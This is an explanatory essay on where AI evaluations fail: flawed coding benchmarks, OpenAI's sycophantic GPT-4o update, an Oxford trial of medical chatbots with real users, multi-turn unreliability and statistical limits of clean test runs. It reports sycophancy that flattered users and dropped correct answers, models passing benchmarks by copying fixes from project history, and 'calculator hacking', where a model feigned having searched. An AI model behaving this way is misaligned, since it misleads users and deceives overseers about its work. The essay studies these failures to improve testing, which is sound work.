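The reviewers found tests that were too strict or checked too little, and instructions that were misleading or left out something the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice because no correct answer fails them, so a reviewer has to think of a wrong answer that would pass.

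The audit also casts doubt on the highest scores. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 73% by the first review's count of broken tasks and 66% by the second's, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least 56 broken tasks. Some of those passes presumably came from lenient tests. Others may have come from correctly guessing what the tests required, or from knowing the original fix.

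The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June because some models didn't need to remember the fix and were copying it from the project's history, which was stored with the code. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a benchmark called DeepSWE. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the ranking's other tests. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

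OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a successor, and it now wants experienced programmers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Its explanation for the flaws applies to every benchmark made from old pull requests. People wrote the original issues and tests for colleagues who could ask questions and argue about details, and they did not intend the issue to contain everything the tests would check.

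### Coding benchmarks at the end of 2026

Several newer benchmarks follow that advice. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for whether they would merge a solution, covering both its design and its behavior. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that misses any of them scores zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found a problem in the original.

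In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The benchmark also separates models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the previous version and by 28 on this one.

Some of the criteria cover requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions one, the model should fix both. This criterion catches a failure that SWE-bench would usually miss, but it resembles the "wide" tests that OpenAI counted as flaws. The difference is whether a careful programmer could have worked out the requirement from the code, and experts can disagree about that. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so an outside audit would be useful.

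Snorkel AI, another company that builds benchmarks, tries to solve the problem of narrow tests in *Senior SWE-Bench* by having an AI agent write tests to suit each submitted solution, following recipes from experts. A solution to the Pylint task would no longer fail because of a function's name, but the grading would depend partly on a model's judgment, which introduces other errors.

Private code is the most direct protection against memorised answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and keeping the code private makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests are fair.

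Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that each leaderboard should publish audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

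## A failure no test looked for: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

SWE-bench's tests checked whether code worked, though they sometimes graded repairs wrongly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too much. None of OpenAI's release tests measured this serious fault. A sycophantic model might abandon a correct answer when the user objects, praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or assure people who have behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

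OpenAI began releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

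### What the reviews had found

The update had gone through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI mentions |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking freely with the model | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
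| User trial (A/B test) | A small number of real users, with their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it as a problem either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Comparing a developer's written rules with its tests is one way to find such gaps.

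The tests and the user trial looked good, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

### What may have caused it

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report any training runs that separated the effects of the changes.

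Later research suggests that sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After training on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after later training on preferences between replies. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a still later stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

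These models are much smaller than GPT-4o, and larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of their example replies. The study also examines how models become sycophantic in the first place, not why one update made a model more sycophantic. But it suggests that a developer who stopped using thumbs data would still need to test for sycophancy.

### Why the offline tests looked good

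Naveed and Fain (2026) show in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* how badly ordinary benchmarks can miss sycophancy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, whose questions contain no hint of what the user believes, and on TruthfulQA, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a different answer.

| Instructions | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy after pushback |
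|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

A developer who looked only at MMLU-Pro would see nearly identical scores for the four models, although one of them gave up almost every correct answer under pressure. Adding a test with pushback reveals this difference.

### Why a larger user trial would not have helped

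The user trial had a different weakness. It could bring out sycophancy, because real people were talking to the model about their own lives, but it graded the model by their approval, so a sycophantic reply would count as a success if users liked it.

The formula for grader error shows the effect. Suppose that 80% of the old model's replies are sound, and that users approve of 90% of its sound replies and 40% of its bad ones:

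0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80

An update then lowers the share of sound replies to 75%. But its bad replies are flattering, and users approve of 80% of them:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.875

The model has become worse, but its approval rate has risen by 7.5 points. The margin of error on this difference is about 3.2 points with 1,000 rated replies per version, and about 0.3 points with 100,000. The larger trial reduces random error but doesn't change the 7.5-point rise, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion. Adding users helps when a failure is too rare to appear in a small trial, or when their ratings are noisy but right on average.

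Experiments confirm that people tend to rate sycophantic replies highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people talked to a model about a real conflict from their past, and the model either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the affirming model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. Asking users to report sycophancy might not work either, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

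This comparison had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It therefore shows that people prefer agreement to disapproval, but not that they want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives them. Naveed and Fain tested that by having 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of their four versions. The accuracy-first version scored lowest on satisfaction, and people rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the model with no special instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic.

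Extra flattery may therefore not explain why users liked the April update, which also contained other changes. Approval would still have been a poor warning sign, since ratings did not fall when the model became much more sycophantic. Because the policy questions had no correct answer, the study does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so the accuracy-first version may have seemed cold.

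### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trial looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them, and to publish the known limitations of small updates.

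In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Doing so could repeat the mistake, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic model.

A better remedy is to grade the same conversations by a different standard, as OpenAI did with its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety and testing, gives sycophancy scores for a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early user trials of the fast version. It was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

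OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what the grader detects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the immediate change was a large improvement, but worries that this kind of training will eventually produce sycophancy too subtle for users to notice. The card's sycophancy section gives no rate of agreement between the grader and people, although the hallucination section gives one of 75% for its own grader.

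In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance. The company had been studying emotional reliance before the April update but had not included it in its release tests.

### Comparing models with human advisers

Agreement is often the right response, so a test of sycophancy needs a standard for how much agreement is too much. Cheng and colleagues used human advice as that standard. The Decoder describes one of their examples, in which someone asks whether it was okay to hang trash on a tree in a park without bins. Fortune (2026) quotes a Reddit user's answer that the park has no bins because visitors should take their trash with them.

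Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The 11 models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. The paper's summary gives the difference as "49% more often", which makes it sound too small, since the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. These figures count only replies that clearly took a side, which the median model did for 885 of the questions, so they do not mean that the models endorsed 87% of all askers.

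The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The human baseline is 0% because the researchers selected only such posts, and individual advisers would not all have agreed with the forum. However, the result held with other baselines, such as the judgments of online workers. An earlier benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found an average rate of 42% across eight models on posts from the same forum, with a range from 18% to 65%.

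Another of ELEPHANT's tests presents the model with the same dispute as told by each side. A model that clears both people is probably siding with whoever is asking. When Naveed and Fain ran this test, GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 25% of 1,591 pairs with no special instructions, 41% with the mildly sycophantic instructions and 63% with the strongly sycophantic ones. The two sycophantic versions both offered users emotional validation 94% of the time, so a test of validation alone would have missed the difference between them.

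Sycophancy scores from different developers are hard to compare because small changes to a test can affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites research in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the score. It also cites a concern that researchers usually rely on automated judges without checking whether people would judge the replies the same way.

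Some recent system cards give sycophancy more attention than others. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also tracks the opposite fault, "wet blanket" replies that discourage users too much, which had become slightly more common. A developer who measured only sycophancy could mistake an overly discouraging model for an honest one. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven main safety points, none about sycophancy. The card does score emotional reliance among users under 18, and the model did better on this than its predecessor.

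### Should the testers have stopped the launch?

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over its expert testers. OpenAI largely agrees, but the testers' unease looks more convincing in hindsight than it could have at the time. They had not identified sycophancy, and even a harmless change in tone will bother some testers. Testers may also enjoy flattery.

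A rule that let any tester's doubts block a launch would delay many good updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. They would block 8 bad updates and 27 good ones, more than three good updates for every bad one. OpenAI has not published the real rates, and its account covers only one case, in which the testers were right.

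The company could have asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong and used them to write a test, without letting the testers decide. Giving the old and new versions the same 50 messages from people describing bad decisions would probably have taken less time than the rollback, and would have given the company results to count instead of a vague impression.

Release arguably also worked as a test, since OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the rollout. OpenAI argues that real use will always reveal some subtle problems that testing misses. For a fault that is mild and easy to reverse, a quick rollback may be more sensible than months of extra testing. But this update reached people who were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old model does not undo any decisions they made because of the new one.

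The public also notices a sudden change more readily than a steady fault. People noticed the April update because it was much more sycophantic than the version they were used to. The GPT-4o that remained in use after the rollback attracted less attention, but in August it still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the fast version of GPT-5.

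## Testing the model without its users: medical advice

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on real users but judged it by whether they liked it. Most tests of a model's medical ability involve no users. The evaluator gives the model a tidy description of a patient that already includes the important symptoms, then grades the reply. Someone who falls ill at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, make sense of the answer and choose what to do next. These tests skip those steps, so they cannot detect failures in them.

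Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*. In their Oxford-led randomised trial, 1,298 adults in the UK judged medical scenarios with or without the help of a language model.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

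The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

For each scenario, participants chose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named all the conditions they considered relevant, and this answer counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models.

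| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the people who used models. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

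A summary by Bean and colleagues concludes that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with the models. This fits the results for naming conditions, but it overstates the results for choosing care, which matters more to a patient. The models neither helped nor hurt that choice.

The gap of about 60 points between the models alone and their users may also exaggerate what went wrong. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so listing several gave more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. On the question about level of care, which allowed only one choice, the gap was at least 12 points on average and was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Even with all the facts, the models alone chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time.

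### What got lost in the conversations

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+. On average, the success rate fell from about 95% when the model had the whole scenario to about 69% in conversation. It then fell to under 35% in the participants' own answers, so more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

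To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who wrote about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but with the full details it would probably have suggested gallstones.

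The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

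Correct suggestions usually came with incorrect ones. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have produced about 34%, so participants could barely tell which suggestions were right. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

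Real conversations alone would therefore not reveal the whole problem. A grader that read only the model's messages would pass about 69% of these conversations because they mention a relevant condition. In at least about half of those, the participant still did not name a relevant condition afterward.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer would normally rely on cheaper tests than a user study, and Bean and colleagues checked whether two of them would have predicted their result. The first was MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of medical exam questions. They selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' success rate on the scenarios. The model's score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got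 the matching scenario right.

The exam scores were also little help in predicting which scenarios people would struggle with. Some of this may be noise, since only ten questions dealt with subarachnoid haemorrhage and six with tinnitus, where a single answer moves the score by about 17 percentage points.

The other test replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o. It was given a scenario and told to play a patient with no medical knowledge, writing short messages in everyday language. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The team ran this test ten times for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 300 conversations.

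| | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients revealed part of the problem with naming conditions, but they chose the level of care as well as the models alone did. Their answers also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. A developer who saw ten successes out of ten might consider that scenario safe, even though real people using the same model would have given a mixture of answers.

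The team then tested whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. If real scores rose point for point with simulated ones, the slope of the line relating them would be 1. Depending on the model, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was effectively no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the slopes are imprecise, but all six are well below 1.

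Other comparisons suggest why simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users write longer and more readable messages, disclose more about themselves and are more easily satisfied. All of this makes the chatbot's task easier. A simulated patient who volunteers everything would remove one of the main causes of failure in the medical trial, which was users leaving out information.

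Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and found that tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the disparity grew with age. An average score from simulated users could hide a failure that mainly affects one group.

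Better simulators may help. Most simulated users are ordinary assistants told to play a part, and developers have trained those assistants to be clear and helpful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces models trained to act as users, which behave more like real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* also found that a model trained on real users' messages came closer to their behavior. A simulator that writes like a real person may still fail to predict whether people will understand medical advice, so new simulators need to be checked against results from real people.

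### The same task, whole and in pieces

The transcripts mix several causes: users leave things out, models misread what they get, and users misjudge the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated one of them by testing what happens when a model receives all the information it needs, but over several messages instead of one.

One of their tasks comes from GSM8K. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. The answer is five hours, because eight of each hour's 20 melt, leaving 12. The researchers split the problem into pieces. A simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will probably say three hours.

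The team did this with 600 instructions covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They tested 15 models and ran every task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could recover from a wrong first attempt.

Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given whole. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on the mathematics problems and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. In a control condition that listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

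A lower average can mean that a model has become less able or less consistent. The researchers separated the two by looking at how its scores varied over the ten runs of each task:

- Aptitude is the score at the 90th percentile, roughly the model's best case.
- Unreliability is the gap between the scores at the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly its best case minus its worst.

Suppose a model solves a task in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only six of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100 because it can still solve the task. The actual results were closer to this pattern than to a general loss of ability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the multi-turn conversations, the best and worst runs of the same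 task were typically about 50 points apart.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models answering too soon. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed a complete solution and then relied on it after new facts had made it wrong. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Removing the deliberate randomness from text generation made GPT-4o much more consistent when it received the whole instruction at once, but in conversation its best and worst runs still differed by around 30 points.

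The team also tried reminding the models of what the user had already said. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Each turn repeating everything so far | 65.3 | 61.8 |

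GPT-4o scores 14 points lower in the fourth row than in the second, even though the last message in the fourth row contains everything the model gets in the second. The difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own mistaken attempts. Losing information from the user's earlier messages is therefore only part of the explanation.

This experiment also relied on simulated users, with the weaknesses described above. The researchers acknowledge that revealing one fact at a time is an extreme way to talk, but in a smaller experiment the two GPT-4o models became much less reliable even when the instruction was split into just two parts. In other ways the simulation made the task easier for the models, because the user never wandered off the subject and always supplied all the information in the end. The researchers therefore think real conversations probably go worse.

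The experiment can help explain why models in the medical trial suggested fewer relevant conditions in conversation, but not why some participants saw the right condition and did not use it.

Later studies found the same effect in other settings. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their performance across four kinds of task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran the experiment on questions that require combining several facts. Models did worse when they received the questions in pieces, whether or not they could look up documents, and the strongest lookup method lost the most points. Single-turn scores did not predict which methods would keep their performance. The original 15 models have all been superseded, though, so the 39% figure is not an estimate for the leading models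 of late 2026.

Training can also reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had enough information, using their own answers to whole instructions as examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks given in pieces, and four other models also improved. A developer who tested only whole instructions would have had no reason to try this training.

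### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that seems to point the other way, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, had to diagnose difficult cases step by step, starting from a short summary. It requested more history or examination findings, ordered tests and revised its diagnosis as results came in. A gatekeeper model held the rest of the case and supplied the requested information. MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of experts to choose each step, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

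EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

This is a much better test of diagnostic skill than a multiple-choice exam. A system cannot pass by recognising the right option, and it has to know what to ask, which it would not need to know if it were given all the details at the start. The benchmark also recorded the estimated cost of the tests each system ordered, so ordering every test would have been noticed. However, the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would often bring in specialists for cases this hard.

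The Oxford trial and Microsoft's study do not contradict each other, because only the Oxford trial had people without medical training use the model. MAI-DxO got its facts from a complete case record, and its answer went to a grader. It never had to deal with a patient who didn't think to mention a symptom, or make its conclusion clear to a layperson. The Oxford participants' conversations failed at both of these points. Microsoft's result is good evidence that the system can solve cases when it gets accurate answers to its questions, but it doesn't show whether the system can get those answers from patients.

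A doctor could supply accurate findings and judge the answer better than a patient could, so testing the model alone is closer to how a doctor would use it. Even so, a model that performs well alone may not help doctors much. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it.

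Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will show whether the system can get the facts from real people. The researchers would also have to question the patients to find out whether they understand its advice.

### Could better models or better design close the gap?

Participants in the Oxford trial used its three models between August and October 2024, and current models know more medicine and make fewer mistakes. But more medical knowledge could add little to how often models suggest a relevant condition when they have the full scenario, because the trial's models already did so about 95% of the time. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too. The participants were also healthy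 people acting out a scenario about a common condition. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

A more promising reply is that chatbots should ask more questions. Andrew Bean, who led the trial, told reporters that chatbots should gather information much as doctors do, and The Star reports that technology companies are working on this. Taking a history is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper turns this into behaviors an evaluator can check, such as whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

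Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for context before answering, and ran four studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued the questions even when an answer took several turns, and in a blinded, randomised comparison they rated this chatbot as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. This is encouraging, because developers might worry that the questions would annoy users. But the sycophancy update also had good ratings, and these ratings don't measure whether people reached the right diagnosis or went to the right place for care.

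Users could also change how they ask. Laban and colleagues varied how many messages the information was spread over, and the models were reliable only when they received it all at once. Giving everything at once is good advice for someone who wants a computer program and knows what it should do, but it is harder for patients to follow, since they often don't know which symptoms matter.

Tests without users can be too harsh as well. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises people how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon reported that the service had underrated the urgency of some emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-tested other leading models and found that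 the answer format strongly affected the rate of such errors, even when the medical content of the advice stayed the same. With the original prompts, six models underrated 17% of the emergencies, and all the underrated cases were versions of one asthma case. Every model recommended the emergency department for the diabetic patient in every structured run. The clinician who reviewed the asthma case doubted that emergency care was the only defensible answer, so some of the recorded failures may not have been failures.

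Cost is the main argument for simulation. The 200,000 conversations in the experiment by Laban and colleagues cost about $5,000. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, for 2,400 responses, which took nearly eight weeks to collect. No developer could do that for every experimental version of a model, but one such trial before launch would be a small expense for a product that will give medical advice to millions of people. It could measure whether a chatbot that asks more questions leads people to the right care.

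## Rare and intermittent failures: what a clean result can rule out

In the Oxford trial, a model gave opposite advice to two people who described a brain bleed in almost the same way. An evaluator who sent either message once would have recorded a success or a failure largely by luck. Evaluators often run a few hundred or a few thousand items once each, while people send popular chatbots billions of messages a day. A failure can therefore occur often in use without appearing in any test run.

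Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing this failure, because 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90. In ten million uses, the same model will give dangerous advice about 1,000 times.

### The rule of three

A clean test rules out high failure rates. Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one trial, and suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures.

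1. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. By convention, the evaluator rules out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

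Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a clean run on it lowers the limit to one in 701.

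These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a clinical trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it had. If a grader passes 30% of failed answers, 1,000 clean trials give the same limit as 700 with a perfect grader, so the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.43%.

The trials must also be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 prompts then provide roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about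 1%.

### When the test does not resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles real use. If a model fails only when the user attaches a spreadsheet, a million clean trials without attachments would not detect that failure. As Kaur points out, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is reason to think the test resembles that use.

One way to make a test resemble deployment is to use real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed names and other identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A model judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After each release, the team compared the forecast rates of misbehavior with the actual rates.

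The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. But the team underestimated "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. In this behavior, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2.

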